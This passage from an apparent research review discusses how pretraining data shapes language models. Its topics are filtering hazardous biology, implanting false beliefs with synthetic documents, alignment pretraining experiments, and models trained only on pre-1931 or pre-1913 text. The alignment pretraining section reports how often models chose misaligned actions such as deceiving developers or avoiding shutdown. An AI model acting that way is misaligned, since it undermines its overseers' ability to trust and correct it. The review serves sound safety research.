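O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that removing a subject from training text doesn't backfire the way removing toxic text can when it makes toxicity harder to control. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

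The filtered models did about as well as chance on a test of the unwanted biology that didn't show the answer options, and their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. They also resisted relearning the material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. But they could use the answer when a passage in the prompt contained it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because precise facts appear in few documents, so a filter can remove them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. Falsehoods resemble both. A filter that removed every mention of broken mirrors should stop a model from repeating from memory the myth that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck. But that model would also never have trained on a refutation, so it might well accept the myth if a user mentioned it, much as the filtered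 models accepted biology from the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing knowledge with falsehood by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to include errors, then adding the results to the last phase of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough biology from the papers to exploit shortcuts in the test. Always picking the longest answer, for example, gets 46% on the original version. They also point out that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors didn't form a coherent account. The synthetic documents that did implant false beliefs, about cake temperatures for instance, all described the same false world.

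Training text can also change how a model expects a certain kind of speaker to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what the corpus contained about AI systems. They trained one model of 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added machine-written news, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the tokens. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and had it choose between two actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. "Matched" questions are those for which the researchers had generated documents about similar situations.

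| Training text | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The unmatched questions are the better evidence, because the training text included more than 2,700 documents about situations like the one in each matched question. The fall from 40% to 6% on the unmatched questions therefore reflects something more general than memorised answers. Adding bad examples had no effect on the unmatched questions, perhaps because the web already contains many stories about treacherous machines.

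The difference survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action on 34% of matched questions, compared with 9% for the one with added good examples. The model with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which fits Li and colleagues' idea that a model can more easily avoid what it represents well. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with misalignment rates of 15.2% and 13.2% after post-training.

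Tice and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minor. Adding good examples throughout training lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%, but accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, and on physical reasoning from 66% to 55%. Adding the examples late lowered the average by about half as much. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting.

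In terms of the mixture formula, the documents changed the model's prediction of what an AI assistant would do, and the prompt then put the model in that assistant's role. The added documents included fiction and news reports, and both may have contributed. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, so it can't show whether a model learns less about real AI systems from a story it recognises as fiction.

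### Models trained only on old text

Training a model on historical text can test whether it adopts the beliefs of the people who wrote that text, because some of what they agreed on has since turned out to be false. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The Ranke-4B models, listed in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Telling a modern model to forget what came later is a poor substitute because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

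So far, researchers have mainly tested what these models know. Luo and colleagues gave them descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measured

surprise = −log₂ p(description and year) / length in bytes.

The historical models assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on modern text, showed little change over the whole period. Luo and colleagues report that talkie can name the US president of 1936, so the cutoffs are not perfect.

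The evidence about belief is mostly anecdotal. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) quotes an answer from talkie that states as fact how many visiting cards a gentleman should leave and how often he may call. Another article on the site, *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, compares talkie to an educated man of the imperial era who is "full of bad ideas". These examples are consistent with talkie having absorbed the beliefs of the people who wrote its training texts, but a model can write in a period voice without representing what it writes as true. Llama mostly did this when Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned it to speak as Darwin.

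Their test would be more informative on a model that was never trained on modern science. For Darwin, they sorted false statements into those that people believed around 1882 and those that he would have recognised as false. Researchers could train a truth probe on claims whose status hasn't changed since then, and apply it to the claim that the luminiferous ether exists. If the model stores whatever most authors wrote, that claim should score as true. A lower score would suggest that the model had used other evidence in the corpus, such as reports of the 1887 experiment that failed to detect the ether. But some authors before 1913 argued against the ether, so undisputed beliefs would make a cleaner test.

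Such a test would also have to distinguish false beliefs from low general ability. On easy science questions, Luo and colleagues' model scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Questions about things unknown to the people who wrote the training text would be of little use. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that explains Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade from the Zhou dynasty. None of those writers believed that, so the explanation is a hallucination rather than an imitative falsehood.

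A model may not need to be trained only on historical text to represent historical opinion. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities of different answers, but commercial models were better at writing answers freely, and no model was fully convincing. For the commercial models, the past is presumably one source among many, as in the mixture formula, while the historical models specialize in that source but are less capable overall.

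### Removing lies, guesses and quotations

None of these experiments removed deception, speculation or quotation from a corpus and then measured how the model represents truth, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried. The work on registers comes closest, but every register mixes several of these kinds of text, and the benchmarks in that work don't measure truth.

Lies would be the hardest to remove, because a filter can't distinguish a lie from a sincere error worded the same way. Speculation and quotation are easier to find, since words such as "suppose" and "according to" usually mark them. But deleting every quotation would also delete much of what the corpus contains about politics and crime, so researchers would need a comparison model trained without an equal amount of text on the same subjects.

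A neater design would keep the claims and remove only the framing. One model would train on "Critics say the bridge is unsafe" and another on "The bridge is unsafe", with the same change throughout the corpus. If the second model had a weaker truth signal, or did worse on the wine stories, the lack of framing would be the cause.
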